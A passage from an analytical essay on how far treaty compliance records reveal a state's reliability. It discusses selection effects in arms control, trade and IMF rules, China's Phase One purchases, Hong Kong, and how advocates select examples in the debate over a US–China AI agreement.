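Downs and colleagues use a model of two countries that tax each other's goods. Without an agreement, both governments set tariffs of 100%, because protected industries reward politicians. Both would be better off if both cut their tariffs, but each would do better still by raising its own tariff while the other kept to the agreement. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Only the threat of facing high tariffs again for some number of periods keeps each country from cheating.

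As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. The reasoning goes as follows.

1. A country benefits from its partner's tariff cut from the first percentage point, because its exporters sell more. This benefit grows roughly in proportion to the cut, or somewhat more slowly.
2. The country's own tariff cut costs it almost nothing at first. At 100% the government has already picked the tariff that suits it best, and a small step away from the best choice makes little difference, much as a step away from the top of a rounded hill loses little height. Further steps lose more and more. The cost grows with the square of the cut, so doubling the cut quadruples the cost.
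3. A government that cheats gets this cost back while still enjoying its partner's low tariff. The temptation to cheat therefore also grows with the square of the cut.
4. Cheating pays once, while punishment takes away the benefits of later periods. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Downs and colleagues use, a benefit in the next period is worth 95% as much as one now. Losing two periods of benefits costs 0.95 + 0.95², or about 1.85 times the benefit of one period. Losing them for ever costs 0.95 / (1 − 0.95), or 19 times.

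The paper's appendix gives a formula from which one can derive the same result. Country A's utility, compared with the starting position, is

U = a·q + b·p² + c·p·q + d·q²

where p is the change in A's own tariff, q is the change in its partner's, a and b are negative, and c is positive. If both countries cut by x, then p and q both equal −x, and A's benefit is |a|x + (b + c + d)x². If A cheats, its best choice is to cut by only kx, where k = c / (2|b|) and lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting one utility from the other shows that cheating gains A an extra |b|(1 − k)²x² in that period. For small cuts the benefit is nearly proportional to x, and the temptation is always proportional to x².

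The table uses simpler figures than the paper to make the consequences easier to see. A cut of x% brings a benefit of x in each period and a one-time temptation of x²/2.

| Tariff cut | Benefit per period | Gain from cheating once | Periods of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 50 | 6 |
| 20% | 20 | 200 | 15 |
| 30% | 30 | 450 | 31 |
| 40% | 40 | 800 | No length is enough |

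At a 40% cut, a state gains 800 by cheating and loses only 19 × 40 = 760 even if the punishment is permanent. With the parameters that Downs and colleagues chose, sustaining a 5% cut takes two periods of punishment, and no punishment can sustain a cut of more than 37.19%. The 37.19% limit is not an estimate for any real pair of countries.

If governments understand their situation even roughly, they will sign treaties near the top of the table and avoid those near the bottom. An observer will then find high compliance and little punishment, and may wrongly conclude that a 40% cut would hold too. An observer can make the same mistake about a single state, because its good record under shallow treaties is weak evidence of how it would behave under a deep one.

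There is some direct evidence that policymakers avoid promises their country might break. In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor presented a hypothetical trade agreement to 95 experienced Americans from government, business and interest groups, including former members of Congress. They varied whether the United States faced a 50% chance of later failing to comply, and whether the agreement had a formal means of punishing violators. Participants were significantly less willing to join when their own country might default. The punishment clause made no difference to this reluctance, which counts somewhat against the theory that states mainly fear formal penalties. Patient participants, who gave more weight to the distant future, were the most reluctant. The experiment supports the idea of selection, at least among Americans, but it doesn't show whether Chinese officials think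 the same way.

### Shallow treaties and ambitious ones

Downs and colleagues found little depth in the arms control agreements that the United States signed between 1945 and the late 1980s. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had under construction. Both sides could still add submarine missiles and improve the weapons they had. SALT II, signed in 1979, required significant cuts in launchers or bombers, but it allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat noted a "remarkable compatibility" between its limits and what both sides were planning to build. Each government could therefore keep most of these promises by following its existing plans.

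Later agreements required much deeper cuts. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and START reduced strategic warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues concede that these look like deep agreements with little enforcement, but suggest that the depth is partly an illusion, because it is measured against the plans of a Soviet system that was disappearing. They remark that nobody would measure NATO's effect by comparing Germany's conduct after the Second World War with its conduct during it. Their argument is stronger for START, signed in July 1991, than for the INF Treaty, signed in 1987, when few people expected the Soviet Union to collapse. It also risks making the theory impossible to disprove, since every deep agreement that succeeds could be counted as shallow in hindsight.

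The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, is an environmental example. Most of the early cuts in emissions came before ratification, and the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded that the treaty formalized reductions that polluters were already prepared to make. This view dates from 1996 and concerns the protocol's early years.

The Washington Naval Treaty, which Downs and colleagues date to 1923, the year it took effect, was a much deeper agreement. It limited the world's largest navies, and several of them exceeded its limits. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each about 20% heavier than announced. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, although the US Navy relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. Downs and colleagues also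 list the battleship *Yamato*, apparently in error, since Japan began building it in November 1937, after its withdrawal from the treaty had taken effect.

#### What a list of breaches can show

To find out why states break their promises, Downs and colleagues prefer a sample of breaches to a sample of treaties because they expect less distortion from selection. Suppose that states have signed 90 easy treaties, which they break 1% of the time, and 10 hard ones, which they break 20% of the time. The hard treaties are only 10% of the total, but they produce 2 of the 2.9 expected breaches, or about 69%. A sample of breaches would therefore consist mostly of cases in which a government had a real reason to cheat.

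Downs and colleagues found a good deal of self-interest in the breaches they examined. Governments broke world trade rules mainly because domestic industries wanted protection, and few claimed confusion or incapacity. Wealthy countries could have monitored their fishing fleets but saw little reason to restrain them when other countries would not do the same. Downs and colleagues also reinterpret the oil tanker rules that Chayes and Chayes admired. Separate ballast tanks were easy to check, but a ship without the right certificate also risked being detained in port, at a cost of some $20,000 a day.

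But these cases are hand-picked, and Downs and colleagues present them as counterexamples, not as typical breaches. A list of breaches also omits undetected ones and doesn't show how many obligations the states had in total, so it is more useful for explaining breaches than for rating states.

#### Depth and enforcement

If deep promises need stronger enforcement, deeper agreements should carry stronger penalties. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reports a test of this on fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, ten provided for specific sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement, and five were too vague to classify. Downs and two colleagues scored each agreement for depth and for enforcement. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, on a scale where 0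 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The correlation is strong, but it is hard to interpret because the researchers measured depth by how much behaviour had actually changed since signature, not by how much change the text required. If two agreements required the same cut and only the one with penalties achieved it, that agreement would get a higher depth score because its penalties worked. The correlation could therefore mean that states attach penalties to demanding promises, that penalties make states keep their promises, or both. Either explanation counts against the view that enforcement is irrelevant, but only the first would show that states match penalties to the depth of their promises.

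### A test on the rules for foreign payments

The best-known statistical dispute about selection concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports, interest and travel. Acceptance is voluntary, but a country cannot formally withdraw it.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used yearly data on 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 to test whether accepting Article VIII changed what governments did. After controlling for growth, trade conditions, the balance of payments and several other influences, Simmons estimated that a country outside Article VIII had an 87% chance of restricting payments, against 69% for an otherwise identical country that had accepted it. The gap peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country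 had last imposed restrictions and had almost vanished by the sixth year. Simmons attributed the effect to reputation, arguing that a government that had publicly bound itself would lose investors' trust if it broke its word.

Simmons's article lists China, which accepted Article VIII in December 1996, among more than forty recent signatories with restrictions in place. This is weak evidence of a breach, because IMF approval would have made the restrictions temporarily lawful, and Simmons did not check whether the IMF had given it.

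von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data. Countries that had signed restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, and those that had not signed did so in 76%. But much of the change came before signature. About four years ahead of signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions began to drop sharply, from 70% to 31%. The IMF usually encouraged a country to liberalise first and urged it to sign only afterwards. Comparing signatories with other countries is therefore a bit like testing a drug by letting patients decide whether to take it.

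Simmons had controlled for measurable influences, but von Stein was concerned about ones that researchers can't measure, such as a government's private commitment to open markets, which could lead it both to sign and to avoid restrictions. Her model had one equation for whether a country signs, one for whether a signatory imposes restrictions, and one for whether a non-signatory does. It allowed the unmeasured influences on signing to be correlated with those on restrictions. The correlation for signatories was −0.53, so the unmeasured influences that made countries more likely to sign also made them less likely to impose restrictions. With this correction, signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had liberalised, and by almost nothing after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens countries, because the effort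 of qualifying deters those that don't intend to comply.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied to von Stein that a government may sign a treaty because it expects to comply, and also later resist the temptation to break it because it has signed. They added that liberalising before signature could be an effect of the treaty, if governments do it in order to join. They also criticised von Stein's method on two grounds.

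- The model included a variable that perfectly identified the years after signature. For 1,232 observations it therefore put the probability of signing above 99.9999%, a symptom of a statistical fault that makes the estimates unreliable even in very large samples.
- Most of the difference from Simmons's result came from other choices, such as how the model handled the passage of time. When Simmons and Hopkins switched off the correction for selection and left everything else alone, the estimated effect for countries that had restricted payments within the past year rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points.

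They then tried matching. For 66 countries that signed during the period, they looked for non-signatories with similar earlier restrictions and a similar estimated probability of signing. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of them, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In the year after signature, the signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than the matched non-signatories.

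The 95% confidence interval around that estimate runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so it includes von Stein's 13, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Matching also assumes that the paired states have no unmeasured differences between them, and such differences were von Stein's whole concern. Simmons and Hopkins tried to reduce the problem by including signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. Their reply makes it hard to believe that selection explains nearly all of the effect, but it doesn't settle how much of the effect remains after accounting for selection.

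Later studies have found both effects. In 2009 Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Camber Warren found that when a country's government moved to the left after an earlier one had accepted Article VIII, restrictions became more likely, as the screening theory predicts, but the commitment still had some restraining effect. *Guest Post by Yon Lupu* introduces a 2013 article on the same problem in human rights. The article used states' histories of joining treaties to estimate how inclined each was to join, then compared similar states. It found that membership of the UN convention on women's rights improved conduct, while the conventions on torture and on civil and political rights had no clear effect.

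If a treaty only screens for states that already want the policy, a signatory's compliance shows what it wanted when it signed, and may end when its government or interests change. Some of that compliance will survive the change if the treaty also constrains its signatories. The most informative parts of a compliance record are therefore the cases where a commitment became inconvenient after the state made it.

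### Estimating depth

To correct for selection, an analyst has to estimate what a state would have done without the promise, which nobody can observe. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation when the state signed or the trend before that, but admit that both are crude.

Suppose a country emits 100 units of a pollutant a year and promises to bring this down to 90 or less in five years. Measured against emissions at the time of signing, the promise has a depth of 10. If emissions were already falling by 3 units a year, they would have reached 85 without the promise, so its depth is zero. If they were rising by 4 units a year, they would have reached 120, so its depth is 30. An advocate can therefore make the country's compliance look trivial or impressive by choosing the baseline.

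Other evidence can narrow the range of estimates of a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. Budgets and procurement plans from before the negotiations show what a government intended. Similar states that didn't sign show what might have happened without the treaty, though they may differ in ways that nobody has measured. Opposition at home also suggests depth, since industries and generals seldom fight a promise that requires nothing of them. An analyst should still report a range of depths, as with estimates of detection, and check whether the conclusion about the state's reliability holds at both ends of it.

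A compliance rate that ignores how much each treaty demands can also be unfair to ambitious states. Hafner-Burton, Victor and Lupu (2011), in *Political Science Research on International Law*, observe that some of the most effective legal institutions have very low levels of formal compliance. A state that promises a 50% cut and achieves 40% has broken its promise, while a neighbour that promises a 5% cut and achieves it has a perfect record after doing an eighth as much.

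Shallow agreements can still be valuable and worth supporting, whatever they show about a state's reliability. Rules for emergencies at sea work because every captain wants to know what the other ship will do, and a hotline between two capitals is useful even though neither side is tempted to cut it.

Some people also hope that shallow agreements will deepen as members get used to cooperating. The Montreal Protocol did deepen: its members agreed in 1987 to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and within five years they had agreed to eliminate them. Cheaper substitutes, a fund for poorer countries and limits on trade with non-members all helped. Critics may have been right that the early treaty was shallow, but that was a poor predictor of how much it would later require.

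The Montreal Protocol may be unusual. Downs compared fourteen environmental agreements that began with soft obligations and broad membership with seven that began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The typical soft agreement achieved significantly less, even after allowing for the number of members, and nearly a third of the soft ones seemed to have achieved nothing. The stricter agreements grew in membership by an average of 308%. The sample is small and has its own selection problem, because the states that founded the strict agreements were probably keener from the start.

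### China's purchases under the Phase One deal

China's record contains at least one promise that was binding, measurable and deep. In January 2020, after nearly two years of rising tariffs, China and the United States signed the Phase One trade agreement. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. The increase was made up of about $78 billion of manufactured goods, $52 billion of energy, $38 billion of services and $32 billion of farm products. This required a large change, as did the terms on which China joined the WTO in 2001, and China accepted it under heavy pressure from American tariffs. China therefore had less freedom than usual to choose what to promise, which makes the case more informative.

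Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, tracked the purchases month by month. China's target for the two years, including both the 2017 baseline and the increase, was about $502 billion. Bown calculated in 2022 that it had bought about $289 billion, or 57% of the target. Farm products came closest, at 83% of their target, while energy reached only 37%.

Bown concluded that China had bought none of the extra $200 billion it promised to buy. Buying at the 2017 rate for two years would have come to about $302 billion, and China bought about $13 billion less than that. The 57% figure consists entirely of trade that was already taking place before the tariff war, so it overstates how much of the promise China kept.

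The 2017 rate is also an imperfect baseline for depth, because by 2019 the tariff war had cut American sales to China well below it. Without the agreement, sales might have stayed at that lower level. The agreement may therefore have increased trade even though China missed the target by a wide margin.

#### Why China missed the target

Chinese officials blamed the pandemic, the global recession and disrupted supply chains. Under the agreement, the two sides would consult if a natural disaster or other unforeseeable event delayed compliance, and it took effect in February 2020, just as China was closing its cities. Travel restrictions made the targets for services unattainable, because tourists and students could not come to the United States. The worldwide grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX, which had begun in 2019, hurt aircraft sales. Bown also considered the targets unrealistic from the start.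 Both governments kept most of their tariffs on each other's goods, which made American products more expensive for Chinese buyers.

The pandemic is a weaker excuse for goods, because China's economy recovered early and wasn't short of money or demand. In 2021 its total imports of goods were worth over 40% more than in 2017, though some of that increase came from higher prices, and much of it consisted of things that the United States doesn't sell in large amounts, such as iron ore.

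The relative success of farm products has two possible explanations. State-owned companies handle much of China's grain trade, so Beijing may have tried hardest where it had the most control. But Chinese farmers were rebuilding their pig herds after a swine fever epidemic and needed imported feed regardless of the agreement.

How much the shortfall reveals about China's reliability depends on how often a reliable state would have missed the target in the same circumstances. Suppose an unreliable state would have missed it 95% of the time, and two people start with even odds that China is reliable. A critic who thinks a reliable state would have missed it only 20% of the time gets a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21, and lowers the probability that China is reliable to 17%. Someone who thinks the target was nearly impossible, so that a reliable state would have missed it 85% of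 the time, gets a ratio of 0.89 and lowers the probability only to 47%.

These two people can agree on all of Bown's figures. Evidence of what Beijing told its state-owned importers to buy in 2020 and 2021, and whether it pressed them when they fell behind, would do more to settle their disagreement than a more exact count of the purchases.

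## How advocates choose their examples

The Phase One shortfall is one episode in a record of hundreds of commitments over more than seventy years, so every writer has to select examples. An opponent of an agreement might cite the missed purchases, the crackdown in Hong Kong and Beijing's rejection of the 2016 ruling on the South China Sea. A supporter might cite the treaties that settled China's borders with twelve of its fourteen land neighbours, which China has largely respected. Both sides can even draw examples from the same commitment. In a paper for the 2026 summit, the America First Policy Institute accuses China of systematically breaking its WTO promises for more than two decades. China's commerce ministry complained that an American report had ignored its "great achievements" in fulfilling those promises, according to The Standard's *China says US made false accusations in report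 on WTO compliance*.

A list of examples is very weak evidence if its compiler went looking for them. Suppose a reliable state has broken 5 of its 100 promises and an unreliable one has broken 20. If someone draws five of a state's promises at random and all five were broken, the state is almost certainly the unreliable one, because there are 15,504 ways to draw five breaches from 20 and only one way to draw five from 5. But an advocate who searches for breaches can list five for either state, so the list doesn't help readers distinguish between the two. They learn only that the state has broken at least five promises. They learn even less from a list of five kept promises, since both states have kept at least 80.

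Writers can choose unrepresentative examples by accident, because they use the cases that come to mind most easily or study only cases that turned out a certain way. They can also deliberately leave out cases that weaken their argument.

### Memorable examples

In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of instances. In one experiment, they played people recordings of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people asked whether their list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Others, asked to write down the names they remembered, recalled about 12 of the 19 famous names and 8 of the 20 less famous ones.

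Broken promises, like famous names, are easy to remember. A breach produces headlines, hearings and sanctions, while another year of keeping a promise usually produces no news. Someone recalling China's record will therefore tend to overestimate the share of promises it broke, even without intending to mislead. The same bias can favour China if the person often attends conferences where Chinese officials speak warmly about cooperation.

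The evidence is mixed on whether vivid examples also persuade better than statistics. In 1980 Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett showed people a videotaped interview with a prison guard who was either humane or brutal. They told some viewers that the guard was typical and others that he was highly unusual. Viewers' opinions of prison guards in general moved towards the guard they had seen, even when they had been told he was unusual. Warning people that an example is unrepresentative may therefore do little to reduce its influence.

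In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982), Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory research and found that most experiments showed no effect of vividness. Concrete language, photographs and video generally persuaded no better than duller presentations of the same information. The main exception was that case histories often outweighed statistics, but that may mean only that people make poor use of statistics. But when Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss pooled earlier experiments in 1997, they found that statistics persuaded slightly better than stories. In 2015 Simon Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Traci Freling and colleagues, in *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (2020), found that stories had the advantage when the subject was emotionally engaging,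 such as a severe threat or the person's own health, and that statistics had the advantage otherwise.

These experiments mostly concerned health, consumer choices and social issues, and their subjects were not officials weighing a treaty. A catastrophe caused by AI is a severe threat, so stories may well have an advantage there, but that is a guess. The case against selected examples doesn't depend on that advantage, because a dull list misleads just as much if its compiler left out the cases that point the other way.

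### Studying only violations

Researchers can make a similar error by choosing cases according to their outcome. The political scientist Barbara Geddes gave the classic warning in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Several scholars had studied fast-growing economies such as South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, saw that their governments had suppressed trade unions, and concluded that this helped growth. When Geddes added the other developing countries, the relationship largely disappeared, because many of them had also suppressed unions but had grown slowly.

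Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, examined four violations:

- Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty
- the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk
- Iraq's defiance of the UN disarmament resolutions after 1991
- North Korea's nuclear programme

They asked the same twelve questions about each case. One was whether the government's character made it likely to break the agreement, and they concluded that authoritarian regimes are less likely to comply than democracies.

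Their sample can't support that conclusion. Three of the four violators were dictatorships throughout, and Germany was a democracy until 1933. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these were the only breaches ever. If dictatorships had made 20 arms control promises and democracies 60, dictatorships would have broken 15% of theirs and democracies under 2%. If dictatorships had made 60 and democracies 20, both would have broken 5%. The four cases would be the same either way, so we can't tell from them which is real. The conclusion may still be true, and Koch and colleagues give plausible reasons for it, such as secrecy and unchecked power. But testing it would require cases in which dictatorships complied and a fair count of breaches by democracies.

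The four cases also can't show how much of the misconduct came from dictatorship and how much from duress. Germany and Iraq accepted their terms after losing a war, and North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under Soviet pressure. Only the Soviet case was free of such pressure. Koch and colleagues conclude separately that governments are more likely to break agreements that others force on them.

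Koch and colleagues do raise the possibility that theirs is a "skewed sample" when discussing whether violations can be deterred. They answer that very few arms control agreements of the past century were never violated. That may be true, but an agreement with 150 members counts as violated if one of them cheats, so the share of agreements violated doesn't show how often a given state, or kind of state, violates its agreements.

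The sample does suit the study's main aim of learning how violators evade enforcement and how other governments respond. It can also disprove a claim that only one kind of state cheats. Koch and colleagues describe how the Weimar Republic, a democracy, secretly evaded the Versailles limits throughout the 1920s. This is awkward for Dodge and Hochberg, who use German conduct under Versailles as a precedent for what happens when a state without the rule of law signs a treaty. The same institute published both works, and both rely on Versailles and the Soviet Union, so treating them as independent evidence counts the same history twice.

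### How many treaties had the Soviet Union broken?

In the 1980s, officials and advisers in Washington had a similar argument about Moscow and produced very different counts of Soviet violations. In January 1984 the Reagan administration sent Congress a report listing seven "violations and probable violations", but cautioned that the evidence was inconclusive in three of them. Outside experts replied that it was inconclusive in all seven, according to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*. Reagan wrote in his message to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984) that Soviet noncompliance increased doubts about the country's reliability as a negotiating partner. Moscow answered that month with its own list of American violations, including the shelters over missile silos.

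A much longer list came out in October. The General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a panel of private citizens, had studied Soviet conduct from 1958 to 1983 and found 17 "material breaches" of nine treaties and four other commitments, plus ten suspected violations. Reagan called the panel bipartisan, while Time described most of its members as hawks and sceptics of arms control. Much of its data came from David Sullivan, a former CIA analyst who had lost his job at the government's arms control agency in 1981. Sullivan had pressed colleagues to endorse what one official remembered as "a laundry list of every Soviet misdeed since the birth of Lenin".

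Reagan had kept the committee's report for ten months before Congress obliged him to release it. In a covering letter, also in the Reagan Library, he wrote that no government agency had formally reviewed or approved its method or conclusions. A White House official told Time that embracing the report would have been "the kiss of death for arms control", since Washington could hardly go on negotiating if everything in it were true. Opponents of arms control had no such reason to avoid the report. *Soviet Treaty Alliance*, an article on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, used it to question the point of treaties with Moscow.

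The committee presented its work as an attempt at a complete history, and it did give a denominator. Time's *A report on arms infractions* gave the committee's verdict as material breaches of half of the 26 arms agreements the Soviet Union had joined. That high share depends on counting whole agreements. If each agreement contained ten separate obligations, 17 breaches would come to 6.5% of 260 obligations. Neither figure is obviously right, since a single secret weapons programme can matter more than dozens of notifications sent on time. A reader needs both to see how much the choice of unit affects the result.

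Supporters of arms control had been selective too. In February 1978, while negotiating SALT II, the Carter administration sent the Senate a detailed summary of alleged Soviet violations of SALT I. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* says the summary was meant to calm critics who feared that Carter wanted the new treaty too much to worry about cheating. Heritage was one of those critics, so its account of the motive deserves some caution.

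The longer list was also partly right, and anyone who had dismissed all such charges because hawks were making them would have missed the radar and the germ weapons programme. Soviet conduct then changed in a way that no one could have predicted from a list ending in 1983. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a review of the American government's later reports, describes nine alleged violations in the 1985 report, but by 1988 the Soviets were fixing some of the problems that American diplomats raised about the INF Treaty, without admitting fault.

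### Lists in the debate about AI

The October 2026 version of MIRI's memo on encouraging signs from China has thirteen entries. Six consist of statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats or official bodies, including a warning from President Xi Jinping about loss of control. Four record the views or signatures of individual scholars. Two are political commitments, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The remaining entry describes an action, the founding of China's AI safety institute, but it didn't fulfil any promise that MIRI mentions. One scientist, Yi Zeng, appears in four of the thirteen entries.

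The memo contains no discouraging statements, no breaches and no account of whether China has kept either commitment. Between July and October MIRI added one entry, about a Chinese standards body that had warned of AI systems improving themselves and resisting shutdown. This selection fits the memo's title, which refers only to "promising signals". The memo is decent evidence that Chinese officials take the dangers seriously, or at least want to appear to. But it is not evidence that Beijing would keep a burdensome promise, because a state that planned to cheat could have made every one of these statements.

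The best-known arguments against an AI deal from 2026 cite surprisingly few broken Chinese promises. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, calls China's record of abiding by its arms control commitments "poor" without naming a case. The two failed treaties that the R Street Institute cites do not involve Chinese breaches. Dodge and Hochberg accuse China of consistently evading the burdens of trade agreements, and support this with a footnote to an article on the decline of the American telecoms industry. The Force Distance Times (2024) gives a more concrete example. In 2006 China agreed to build its nuclear energy programme around a reactor from the American company Westinghouse. Over the next decade, entities tied to the Chinese government stole the company's designs, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor.

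McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, relies mainly on conduct. He describes the smuggling of American chips and the copying of American models through "distillation", or training a model on another's output. Both are good reasons for suspicion, but smuggling breaks American export rules, and McGuire identifies no Chinese promise that either would breach. He also cites the AI talks of 2024, where Chinese diplomats complained to American technical experts about export controls, and he treats this mismatch between political and technical counterparts as a sign of Chinese intentions. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the mismatch stalled the meeting, but treats it as a planning problem that both governments could fix.

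Chang (2026), in *Are Trump and Xi making a genuine breakthrough*, lists four promises about the synthetic opioid fentanyl that Xi made to American presidents, in 2016, 2018, 2023 and 2025. According to its subtitle, Xi violated them all. That is too simple for at least the 2018 promise. After making it, China put all fentanyl-type drugs under control as a class from May 2019, and direct shipments of finished fentanyl to the United States fell sharply. Chinese suppliers then sold the ingredients to Mexican gangs, so the American death toll did not fall. Whether China kept that promise depends on whether one judges the rule it passed or the harm that followed.

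Harding and Smith (2026) take a different approach in *The Trump–Xi Summit*, although their publisher, the Heritage Foundation, is critical of Beijing. They start from the four Chinese commitments that the White House listed after Trump and Xi met at Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and check what had happened by May 2026. They judge that China had generally carried out the steps that were easy to verify and seemed on track with its soybean purchases. They found partial cooperation on fentanyl. China had controlled 13 more chemicals, announced seven arrests and given the FBI "critical intelligence" for a case in Ohio, but had announced no convictions. They suspect that Beijing is using enforcement as leverage. Because the White House wrote the list before anyone knew the results, Harding and Smith couldn't leave out the soybean purchases when these turned out to favour China.

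| Text | What it includes | What it leaves out | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 13 encouraging entries | Breaches, discouraging statements, whether China kept its commitments | Almost entirely statements |
| McGuire | The 2024 talks, chip smuggling, copying of models | The cases behind the "poor" arms control record | Mostly conduct, little of it covered by a promise |
| Chang | Four fentanyl promises | The effect of the 2019 controls on direct shipments | Promises and results |
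| Harding and Smith | All four Busan commitments on the White House list | Earlier agreements | Conduct measured against promises |

### Hong Kong

Critics of Beijing often cite the Sino-British Joint Declaration, the 1984 treaty under which Britain handed Hong Kong back to China in 1997. The example is vivid because newspapers photographed arrests in Hong Kong, and it involves a binding commitment that both governments registered with the United Nations.

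China declared in the treaty that Hong Kong would enjoy "a high degree of autonomy, except in foreign and defence affairs". The city would keep its own laws, independent courts with the power of final judgment, and responsibility for public order. Its residents would keep their freedoms of speech, the press and assembly. These policies were to remain unchanged for 50 years. The treaty required elections for the legislature but allowed Beijing to appoint the chief executive after local "elections or consultations". The aim of choosing both by universal suffrage comes from the Basic Law, the mini-constitution China enacted in 1990, so China's failure to introduce it does not by itself breach the treaty.

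British governments have reported on Hong Kong every six months since the handover, and for many years they found that the arrangement generally worked well. Britain first alleged a serious breach in 2016, after the bookseller Lee Bo disappeared from Hong Kong and turned up in mainland custody. It alleged three more within nine months in 2020 and 2021:

- In June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law without passing it through Hong Kong's legislature.
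- In November 2020 it introduced rules to disqualify elected legislators.
- In March 2021 it rewrote the electoral system so that only approved "patriots" could stand.

Britain has since said that China is in ongoing non-compliance. In February 2026 a Hong Kong court sentenced Jimmy Lai, a newspaper owner and British citizen, to 20 years in prison.

China denies any breach. In 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman called the Sino-British Joint Declaration a historical document that no longer had practical significance. Officials have since argued that the promises about Hong Kong were a unilateral statement of Chinese policy, that Britain has had no right to supervise the city since 1997, and that the security law restored order after the violent protests of 2019. They add that the Basic Law required Hong Kong to pass its own security legislation and that the city had failed to do so for 23 years.

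Britain has the better case on the text of the Joint Declaration. The claim that China's promises were unilateral is weak. China did make them in its own name, but in paragraph 7 both governments "agree to implement" them, and paragraph 8 makes the declaration and its annexes equally binding. The argument about security is stronger, since the protests were serious and any government would want a security law. But it doesn't explain why Beijing had to bypass the local legislature or restrict who could stand for election, when the treaty made Hong Kong responsible for public order and promised to leave its way of life unchanged.

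How much this shows about reliability depends partly on the years before 2016. In 2003 the Hong Kong government withdrew a security bill after about half a million people marched against it, and Beijing accepted this. Beijing therefore kept its promise under some pressure. But Hong Kong was also much more valuable to Beijing then. Its economy was about 18% the size of the mainland's in 1997 and less than 3% by 2020, while open opposition to the Communist Party had grown. The episode is consistent with a state that keeps an inconvenient promise while doing so is useful and breaks it when it threatens the party's control.

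For AI, the Hong Kong case is most relevant to pledges that would limit Beijing's control, such as letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. It also suggests that Beijing may reinterpret an agreement instead of openly withdrawing from it, so drafters should avoid language that a party could later call a statement of its own policy. The case is less relevant to pledges backed by reciprocal restraint, because Britain had very little with which to retaliate after it handed over Hong Kong, whereas the United States could resume whatever an AI agreement had stopped.

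American policy on Hong Kong has itself shifted with relations with China. Harding (2026) reports in *Xi Comes to Washington* that weeks after China released an imprisoned pastor in July 2026, the Trump administration partly lifted the sanctions and trade restrictions it had imposed over Hong Kong in 2020. The State Department repeated at the time that the city was no longer autonomous enough to deserve separate treatment.

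In 1987 China made Portugal nearly the same promises about Macau that it had made Britain about Hong Kong, but hardly anyone mentions Macau in arguments about China's reliability. Macau had little organised opposition and passed its own security law in 2009, so the promises were easier to keep, although the authorities there disqualified pro-democracy candidates in 2021. Anyone who counts Hong Kong should also count Macau, but give it less weight because it was an easier test.

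### When one breach is enough

Advocates have a good defence for choosing examples selectively. Someone deciding whether to sign an AI agreement with China needs to know what it would do when the stakes were high and detection was unlikely, not how it behaves on average. Most of its record consists of promises about postal services, fisheries and aviation, which are not evidence of this. In 1980, an accurate list of every commitment the Soviet Union had honoured would have been very misleading, because it would have left out the case that mattered, the germ weapons programme.

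Bayes' rule supports this defence. Suppose a reliable state would commit a grave breach in 2% of such tests and an unreliable one in 30%. A single grave breach then has a likelihood ratio of 0.02 / 0.3, or 1/15, and lowers an observer's confidence that the state is reliable from 50% to about 6%. The twenty easy promises in the previous section, which raised the odds by half, would only raise that to about 9%.

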